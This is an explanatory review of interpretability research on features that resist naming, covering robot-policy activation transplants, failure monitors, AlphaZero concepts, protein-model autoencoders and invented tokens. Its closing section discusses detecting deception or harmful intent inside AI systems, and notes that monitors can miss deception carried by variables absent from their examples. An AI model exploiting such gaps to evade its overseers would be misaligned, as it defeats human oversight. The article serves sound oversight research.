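SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of two very different results. Transplants into the action expert overrode task B 78.6% of the time, while transplants into the vision-language part did so 25.6% of the time. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to its interleaved design, in which the action expert's layers alternate between reading from the vision-language part and reading from the expert's own plan. Their edit was also weaker in SmolVLA, because they replaced only what a layer's feed-forward part adds to the residual stream, whereas in the other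 policies they replaced the layer's whole output.

On π0.5, the content of the transplant clearly matters, because random vectors of the same length gave an override rate of 45.5% over 200 episodes, close to chance. When recorded activations were mixed with live ones, the effect grew with the recorded share. With 25% recorded activity, 4 of 35 episodes followed task A, and success at task B fell from 97% to 54%. With 50%, 34 of 35 followed task A. This dose-response curve measures the share of episodes, and a curve in centimetres would reveal more about what the activations control.

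### What a 99.6% override rate means

The experiment's design almost guarantees the high rate on π0.5. The researchers overwrote the last layer of the action expert at every position of the plan. After that layer, the network only converts the result into a movement, so the new scene can no longer change the plan. π0.5 builds each plan from random noise, and when the researchers also reused the noise from the recording, the output matched the recorded movement exactly. Even a policy that tracked every object perfectly would repeat an old movement if someone overwrote its last layer this way.

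The order of the recorded steps also mattered less than the researchers' term "motor program" suggests. Shuffling the steps of task A lowered the override rate from 100% to 87% on one version of π0.5 and to between 70% and 83% on the three fine-tuned versions. A step can evidently count for task A because it goes in roughly the right direction. By a stricter measure that compares whole paths, the arm's path was closer to task A in 91% of LIBERO-Goal episodes but in only 46% of 24 long episodes, though the researchers attribute the low figure to transplants that cut the long rollouts short.

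Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial arm, with π0.5 fine-tuned on seven tasks. They transplanted activations between two of the tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. The arm performed the transplanted task in 26 of 26 rollouts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, where it often failed to grip the soft toy. It never performed the other task without a transplant, and it did so in one of 48 rollouts with random vectors.

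They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 rollouts, the arm went to the old position, closed its gripper and later opened it at the recorded position. If another block was in the old position, the arm picked that up. When the researchers swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

Without a transplant, the same policy reached for the moved object. So the policy as a whole can follow an object to a new place, but the activations in its last layers specify a path to a fixed location. The label "put the toy in the bowl" would have been wrong for those activations, and only moving the toy would have revealed the error.

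### Moving the cup

The cup feature needs the same kind of test, with the cup and its usual place separated:

| Scene | If the feature represents the cup | If it represents the place |
|---|---|---|
| Cup in its usual place | Active; amplifying it sends the arm to the cup | Active; amplifying it sends the arm to the cup |
| Cup moved, nothing in its place | Active; the arm goes to the new place | Inactive, unless the arm heads for the old place; amplifying it sends the arm there |
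| Cup moved, bowl in its place | Active; the arm goes to the cup | Active if the arm heads for the bowl; amplifying it sends the arm there |

The weaker tests use only the top row, where both columns are the same, so a feature for the place would pass them all. It would predict new episodes, survive the control tasks, make the arm pick up the cup when amplified, beat random edits and return in every training run. Even moving the cup doesn't show whether "the place" is relative to the robot or to the rest of the scene. An engineer could settle this by moving everything on the table together, which Grant and colleagues say they did not do.

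On common benchmarks, a feature for the scene is likely to be confused with a feature for the task. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy given no instructions succeeded 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of the time on the three LIBERO suites where the task can be inferred from the scene, but only 9.8% on LIBERO-Goal. On those three suites, the two features would be active in the same episodes.

An engineer can also change the instruction and keep the scene the same. Grant and colleagues changed the object's name in 220 LIBERO-Object episodes and found no significant change in where π0.5's hand ended up. With an empty instruction, π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Object fell from 91.0% to 31.6%. Wulff and Cangelosi also found that π0.5 reacts strongly to empty instructions. π0.5 seems to need an instruction to carry out the task but doesn't use the noun to aim.

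An edit early in the network is a fairer test of a goal, because later layers can still combine it with what the camera shows. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words and added one direction to an early layer of π0.5's backbone. The policy then completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 139 for the real instruction and 12 for the filler alone. A random direction of the same length gave 6, and the direction for another task gave 2. The other task's direction is a much better control than a random one because it is just as natural an edit. The researchers didn't move the objects. If they had, and the arm had still found them, the direction would have passed the test that the last layers failed.

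Changing the scene can also show where information about an object's location gets lost. In 300 episodes with rearranged objects, *ProbeAct* (2026) compares the target position predicted by a probe on OpenVLA-OFT's activations with the position where the gripper first closes. In successful episodes, the probe was off by 3.4 cm and the gripper by 7.8 cm. In failed ones, the probe was off by 10.4 cm (the paper's text gives 12.4) and the gripper by 34.9 cm. The paper concludes that the information for a correct grasp was still there. This overstates the result, because an error of 10 cm would miss most cups, but the activations clearly held better information about the target's position than the movement used.

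### Recognising a feature without describing it

People can check a feature without finding a word for it. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021), Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues used a forced-choice test on an image classifier. Participants saw images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. They were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images generated to show what activates the unit, compared with 50% for guessing.

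Participants don't have to say what the strong images share. They only need to recognise it again, which is the ability McDowell required of someone who thinks "that shade". But choosing between a strong and a weak image is fairly easy, and a participant can succeed by noticing something that accompanies the real trigger, as with the cup and its place.

Zimmermann and others addressed this in a second study the same year, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They asked participants which of two patches in an image would change a unit's activation more if covered. Participants were right 60% of the time with no examples, and between 66% and 68% with various kinds of examples. People learned much less about which part of an image mattered than one might expect from the 92%. In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues used the first kind of test on nine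 image models and found that none was easier to interpret than a classifier from almost a decade earlier.

There doesn't seem to be a published version of this test that uses video clips for robot policies or video models, but one would be simple to build. Participants could watch short clips in which a feature is strongly or weakly active, then choose which of two new clips activates it more strongly. A second group could see a single frame from each clip. If both groups did equally well, the feature probably doesn't depend on movement. The clips would have to vary the cup and its location separately, and some may need slow motion. Features that track force would be harder to test, because grips of 6 and 10 newtons can look identical. Participants might have to feel the force through a handheld device.

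### Can internal features predict failures?

A feature that warns that a robot is about to drop something may be useful to an engineer even if no one knows what the feature means. Several studies from 2026 train monitors on a policy's activations to give such warnings. If a monitor works on new tasks, the activations it uses carry useful information, whether or not anyone can name it. But the monitor also has to outperform simpler ones that use only the robot's movements, since a person can often tell from those alone that something is going wrong.

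Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, built a monitor that never looks inside the policy. Its main inputs are how much two successive plans disagree about the same future moments and how large the planned movements are. It also receives the elapsed time and the instruction. They compared it with SAFE, an earlier family of monitors that read the policy's internal activations. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, compared the same two approaches and got the opposite result. These are scores on tasks that the monitors hadn't seen in training:

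| Study | Policy and tasks | SAFE-MLP (activations) | ActProbe (movements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | π0, LIBERO | 58.9 | 71.4 |
| Huang and colleagues | OpenVLA, LIBERO | 67.9 | 73.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | GR00T, RoboCasa | 61.5 | 76.3 |
| Huang and colleagues | π0.5, RoboCasa | 71.0 | 73.8 |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 39.9 | 26.7 |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | GR00T, LIBERO-10 | 39.2 | 30.1 |
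| Podolinsky and colleagues | GR00T, new skills in LIBERO-X | 23.5 | 13.6 |

The two sets of scores use different scales. Huang and colleagues report AUROC over the first quarter of each rollout, and guessing scores 50 on that measure. Podolinsky and colleagues count only alarms that come before the failure begins, and only at settings where at most 40% of successful rollouts cause a false alarm. On their scale, guessing scores at most 20.

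Each team found that its own approach worked better, and neither experiment shows why. The tasks differ, and a signal that separates failed from successful rollouts early may not be the one that rises just before a mistake. Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor reads activations and learns only from the steps before a failure. It scored 47.9, 47.4 and 39.0 in the three settings above, and was the best of nine methods in four of six tests on unseen tasks. The team used a language model to mark when each failure began in the videos, so errors in its timing would affect all of these scores.

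Combining movements and activations may work better than using either alone. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran OpenVLA on 1,400 rollouts with changes to lighting, layout, camera position and other conditions, and 649 of them failed. After 60 movements, their monitor reached an AUROC of 0.85 on held-out tasks, compared with 0.79 without the activations recorded during the rollout. They had used a standard statistical method to compress those activations into 32 numbers, none of which has a name, but which contain information about failure that the movements so far don't show.

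Ahmed and colleagues make the opposite comparison, between named features and the full activation. In simulation, a monitor that used only π0.5's named features detected failures with an AUROC of 0.991, and one that used the full activation reached 0.988. The unnamed part of the activation didn't measurably help on these four tasks. However, the scores leave almost no room for improvement, and the researchers didn't test a monitor that uses only movements. On a real arm, the two monitors scored 0.70 and 0.74 on one task and 0.60 and 0.61 on another. There were so few attempts that guessing could explain all four scores.

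On two OpenVLA suites, 29% to 38% of the full-activation monitor's alarms came before anything had gone wrong. The monitor may have detected the first signs of trouble, or it may have responded to starting positions from which the policy often fails. Detecting those positions would still be useful to an engineer but would reveal little about how the policy moves. *Embodied Interpretability* offers a way to look for such weaknesses from outside the network, by masking parts of the camera image. Policies whose movements depended more on irrelevant parts of the image did worse in new surroundings.

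In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla trained probes on π0.5's action expert to compare how well different internal signals predict failure. The best predictor was the confidence of a probe for the direction of movement. Probes for the state of the gripper were weaker predictors. Probes with random labels did not predict failure as well as the direction probe, so the signal depended on the direction of movement and not just on having a probe.

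How much an alarm is worth also depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of failures in time and raises a false alarm in 20% of successful rollouts. If the robot fails in one rollout out of ten, the share of alarms that are real is

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25

so three alarms out of four would be false. On a robot that fails half the time, the same monitor would be right in three alarms out of four.

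An engineer could test whether an unnamed feature is useful by adding it to a monitor that already has the movements, the elapsed time and the starting positions, then checking whether predictions improve on new tasks. The cup feature might improve them even if its label is wrong. If it tracks where the cup used to stand, and the camera shows the cup somewhere else, strong activity would mean that the gripper is about to close on nothing.

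## Does the problem extend to chess, proteins and other wordless abilities?

Like robot policies, networks trained on chess or protein sequences can have useful features that people struggle to name. A chess program can choose a move based on features that no grandmaster has put into words, and a protein network can respond to a pattern that no biologist has described. In one respect, these cases are easier to study than a robot's handling of a wet cup, because chess players can write down a position completely and biologists can compare a feature with decades of laboratory results.

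### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero combines a neural network, which rates positions and proposes moves, with a search through possible continuations. It became a superhuman chess player by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's representations, so existing chess terms describe part of what AlphaZero learned.

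Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the part that those terms miss. They assumed that when AlphaZero chooses one continuation over another, some concept explains the preference. They represent this concept as a vector *v* that satisfies

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻

at every step *t*. Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the activation *t* moves into the chosen continuation, and *z*ₜ⁻ is the activation at the same point in a rejected one. For something AlphaZero tries to avoid, such as losing a piece, the inequality points the other way. Suppose that activations had only two entries, and that the chosen continuation gave (2, 5) and then (4, 3), while the rejected one gave (1, 5) and then (1, 4). The vector (1, 0) would satisfy the condition at both steps, but (0, 1) would fail at the second. Among the vectors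 that qualify, the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. (A vector of zeros would also qualify, so the calculation must require some minimum difference.)

Many of the resulting vectors stand for familiar ideas or fit only a single position. The researchers narrowed them down in three ways:

1. They searched only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, disagreed about the best move. Concepts from these positions are likely to be ones that AlphaZero learned late.
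2. They tested whether a concept was *teachable*. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished one less than 20% of the time in positions that exemplify the concept. It trained on some of these positions, with the finished AlphaZero's preferences as the answers, and then faced others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
3. They tested whether a concept was *novel*. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, and found the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt its vector more accurately than the human ones did, however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

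Of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both tests. "Novel" has a narrow meaning here, because an idea that players understand but rarely get to use could also pass.

Teachability tests a concept without anyone having to name it. The researchers use *v* to choose both the training positions and the test positions. If *v* were an arbitrary direction, these positions would have nothing useful in common, and studying some of them would help no more than studying random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples they show, students learned much more from the concept's positions than from random ones. This test is stricter than the forced choice between images because the student must act on the pattern, not just recognise it. But the student may learn something that merely accompanies the concept, such as a typical arrangement of pawns, much as a feature for a cup's usual place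 can be mistaken for a feature for the cup.

The researchers then taught the surviving concepts to people. Four grandmasters took part, whom an earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a label for any concept. These are the numbers of puzzles in which they chose AlphaZero's move:

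| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error seems too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses adding up to 11 puzzles, the standard error should be at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than chance would usually produce, but by a much smaller margin than the paper suggests.

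A bigger weakness is that no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, although some of the student networks did. The players may just have learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero. The researchers mention this possibility but think it is less likely for players who routinely look for unusual ideas. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier by chance. On the other hand, the scores may understate what the players learned, because players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

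The description of one concept adds little. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop, and Black pushes a pawn to drive it away. The bishop retreats to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately, but the pawn's advance has weakened Black's king, which later makes a queen sacrifice work. In another puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The researchers describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. That description would fit many games, and they concede that it may not be clear what the two puzzles share. The grandmaster who studied them still improved from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. Teaching didn't always work. One player, who was taught a concept that favours space over material, found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but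 rejected AlphaZero's move in another puzzle afterwards.

Engineers could use the first half of this procedure on robots. They could collect moments when an unnamed feature is strongly active, train a weaker policy on them, and test whether it handles new slips better than one trained on the same number of random moments. The second half would be harder to copy because someone who watches a robot's fingers tighten can't feel or reproduce the force, whereas a grandmaster can play any move AlphaZero plays.

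### Protein features that match no database entry

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Protein language models learn from the sequences alone, mostly by filling in hidden amino acids. Their vocabulary is amino acids, so projecting an activation onto it would give a list of amino acids, not a word for what those amino acids do. Researchers instead train sparse autoencoders and compare the resulting features with databases of known protein parts.

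In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) extracted 10,240 features from each of the six layers of the smallest version of ESM-2, a widely studied protein model. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept in Swiss-Prot, an expert-reviewed protein database, compared with at most 46 single neurons in any layer. Across all layers, fewer than 20% of features had a match.

Even a match can be very coarse. Simon and Zou combined precision *P* (how often the concept is present when the feature is active) and recall *R* (how much of the concept the feature covers) into one score:

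F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A feature needs an F1 score above 0.5 to count as a match. One feature is active at only two amino acids in a type of region that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is perfect, but it covers only 1.1% of the region, so its F1 score would be 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore count a region as found if the feature is active anywhere in it, which raises the score to 1. This is a sensible way to detect a connection, but it gives a feature for two amino acids the name of the whole region.

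The proportions also depend on what researchers count. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts how many known concepts have a matching feature. In a version of ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters, 233 of 476 concepts had one, compared with 72 to 95 in the smallest version. *RumiFold* (2026), about a language model that learned to fold proteins, reports labels for 13.7% of the features in a version trained to predict what proteins do, and for 1.1% in an untrained dictionary. The share was higher, at 21.3%, for the input that RumiFold receives from another protein model, but those labelled features covered only 17 of 141 known types of binding site. RumiFold's own representation covered 32, even before training on protein function. A smaller share of labelled features therefore doesn't mean a network represents less known biology.

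A language model can label every feature. GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features of the autoencoder used in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026). Simon and Zou tested this kind of description by having Claude describe about 1,200 features and then use the descriptions to predict how strongly each feature would respond to new proteins. The median correlation with the real values was 0.72, and it hardly depended on how well the feature matched Swiss-Prot. But Claude predicted only each feature's highest activity anywhere in a protein, so a description could do well by naming the right protein family without showing which amino acids matter.

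### A discovery or an artefact?

Researchers can rule out some artefacts by training an autoencoder on a network with scrambled weights. When Simon and Zou did this, no feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds matched single amino acids, so a match to a single amino acid doesn't show that the network learned anything. The control doesn't help much with features that match nothing, because the scrambled network also has many of them.

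An unmatched feature may also reflect a gap in the database. Simon and Zou found a feature that marks a short pattern called a Nudix box. It was strongly active in one protein where Swiss-Prot lists no Nudix box but another database, InterPro, does. Such gaps are probably common. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short functional patterns contained only about 350 entries in 2025.

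When no database label explains a feature, researchers can compare the feature with measurements of the protein. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) describes the surroundings of each amino acid with 44 numbers, mostly about how the chain bends, twists and touches itself, and trains a classifier to predict from them where a feature is active. In the fourth layer of the smallest ESM-2 model, 93% of features had a statistically significant relation to these numbers, compared with 61% for database labels for single amino acids.

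Most of these relations were weak. On a scale where guessing scores about 0.01 and perfect prediction scores 1, 82% of the geometrically annotated features in that layer scored below 0.3 and only 6% scored above 0.6. The method was more useful for telling apart features that share a name. Four features had the same database label, "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", but responded to differently shaped parts of that region. The results may also be circular, because AlphaFold, another neural network, predicted most of the shapes. Setlur and colleagues checked a few cases against laboratory-measured shapes.

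The researchers also tested whether ESM-2 uses such features. One feature was associated with the distance along the chain between amino acids that end up close together in the folded protein. As the researchers gradually removed it, the model's predictions of which amino acids touch changed steadily. This is better evidence that the model uses the feature than a database match, because it shows that changing the feature changes the predictions.

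Simon and Zou's experiment with glycine, an amino acid that recurs at every third place in collagen-like proteins, found two kinds of feature for which "glycine" would be a correct label, though they affected the model's predictions differently. Some features were simply active on glycine, and strengthening them at one place raised the model's probability of glycine only there. Three other features responded to the repeating pattern. Strengthening them at one glycine also raised the probability of glycine three places later and, to a smaller extent, at further repeats.

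Finally, biologists can make a protein and measure what it does. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes features linked to how much heat nanobodies (small antibody fragments) can withstand. Some point to chemical bonds already known to stabilise the molecule, and others to amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. A laboratory could replace those amino acids and measure the melting temperature. A change would confirm the prediction even if nobody had a term for the feature.

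Less evidence is available for DNA. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) reports features for single DNA letters and for known sites where gene-controlling proteins attach. These features match entries in an existing database, so they show that the method recovers known biology but not whether it can find anything new.

### Inventing words for what networks represent

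If no existing word fits a feature, people could invent one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that they should, because humans and machines divide up the world differently. Familiar words also encourage researchers to see human ideas in a network. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and people called it the sentiment neuron. A new word would remind researchers that the neuron may differ from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has yet studied.

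One objection is that people can describe new things with existing words. The paper mostly accepts this but replies that long descriptions are awkward to use. People who had to describe a house each time they mentioned one would have trouble talking about houseboats. This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't show that understanding is impossible without them, as the title claims. Another objection is that machines will think more like people as they improve. The paper replies that a system with superhuman abilities is more likely to have concepts that people lack, and AlphaZero is some evidence for this.

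In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on Gemma, a small language model from Google. They added a new token to its vocabulary, starting from the vector of an unrelated word, and trained only that vector. They used 2,100 examples in which a question ended with "Give me a … answer", with the new token in the gap. The training favored answers that showed the intended property, such as being one sentence long, over Gemma's usual answers. Since the rest of the model is unchanged, Gemma behaves exactly as before whenever the new token is absent.

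The researchers measured how far the word moved Gemma from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

gap closed = (result − usual) / (examples − usual)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, while the examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, shortening Gemma's answers to about two sentences. Across seven properties, including flattery and wrong answers, the average share of the gap closed was 92%.

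They also asked Gemma what the new words meant. It had seen no definitions, but it described the word for wrong answers as meaning a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful ones. Such a description could be made up, so the researchers used a *plug-in evaluation*, replacing the new word with the description and measuring whether the answers changed in the same way. Descriptions that a second model compiled from Gemma's replies to 12 questions closed 83% of the gap on average. This is a stronger test than the reconstruction scores of natural language autoencoders, because it measures how the description affects the answers. Gemma could follow one of the words much better than it could explain it. That word made Gemma use "like" very often and closed 103% of the gap, but its description closed only 32%.

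Plug-in evaluation also turned up what the researchers call *machine-only synonyms*. When asked for synonyms of the one-sentence word, Gemma suggested "lack", among others. Asking for "a lack answer" means little in English, but it cut Gemma's answers to an average of 15.8 sentences, which closes 65% of the gap. It also cut the median answer of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The two models may agree because their training overlapped. Either way, a description can have the intended effect on a model and still mislead human readers.

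### A new word without any text around it

These experiments depended on a model that reads and writes sentences. π0.5 accepts instructions, so an engineer could add a new token to "lift the cup" and train its vector on recordings in which the grip suits the cup's weight. If the policy can already adjust its grip, the token might become a useful way to control it. Training the token probably couldn't add an ability the policy lacks, because only one vector changes. The action expert, like AlphaZero and ESM-2, couldn't describe the token's meaning in words.

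For networks like these, a new word can help only the people who study them. Chess players say "fork" for an attack on two pieces at once, and the word is useful because they have all seen forks on a board. Someone could name the AlphaZero concept with the provoked pawn, but anyone trying to understand the name would still have to study the positions. For the same reason, a new word for a grip feature would have to come with recordings and force measurements. The word would then make the feature quicker to discuss and easier to look up, but it wouldn't add any information to the measurements.

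### Would labelled features reveal a dangerous system?

People who want to detect dangerous behaviour inside AI systems need to know how much unnamed features matter. *Position* argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, but acknowledges an opposing view that the most important problems involve known concepts. Applied to safety, this view would mean that overseers can look for deception and harmful intent, which already have names, and leave other features unlabelled.

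Much of the evidence supports looking for known dangers directly. *Position* reviews a study by Kantamneni and others with 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers did no better with an autoencoder's features than with the original activations. In a study by Wu and others, four simpler methods beat autoencoders at detecting concepts from a list of 500. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made autoencoders a lower priority. Ahmed and colleagues' failure monitor did no worse in simulation when it used only named features. But the language-model studies favour probes over labelled dictionaries, so an overseer with good examples of deception may not need a dictionary.

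Such a probe depends on its examples. Deception is a kind of behaviour, and a network might produce it through several internal variables, some of which are inactive in every example.

The case for caring about unlabelled features rests on findings that nobody would have thought to look for. *Position* cites a study by Movva and others of the human ratings that developers use to train language models. The researchers used an autoencoder to look for features of an answer that predict whether people prefer it. People often preferred toxic answers and often rejected answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. An overseer who had checked only a list of expected problems could easily have missed both patterns. Claude's Russian answers to English prompts were similarly unexpected.

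However, all of these discoveries were easy to put into words once someone had made them. *Position* defines a concept by its description in natural language, and calls it unknown if researchers couldn't have specified it beforehand. The findings are therefore good evidence that a fixed list of dangers is too short, but they don't show that any danger lacks a name. The AlphaZero study comes closest to showing that a network can use knowledge that nobody can describe well, but that knowledge is about chess moves, which are harmless.

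More than 80% of the features in Simon and Zou's protein model had no database label, but many could be noise or fragments of known patterns, so their number doesn't settle the question either. Overseers would learn more by repeating Ahmed and colleagues' comparison of named features with the full activation, this time for misbehaviour in new situations. If the full activation did clearly better, the named features would be missing something that matters.

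Either result would apply only to misbehaviour that people can recognise. If a system causes harm that nobody notices, overseers have no examples to train or test a monitor on. An active "deception" feature could still warn them, especially if suppressing it changes what the system does. If the feature stays inactive, they learn only that the system isn't doing what that feature detects.
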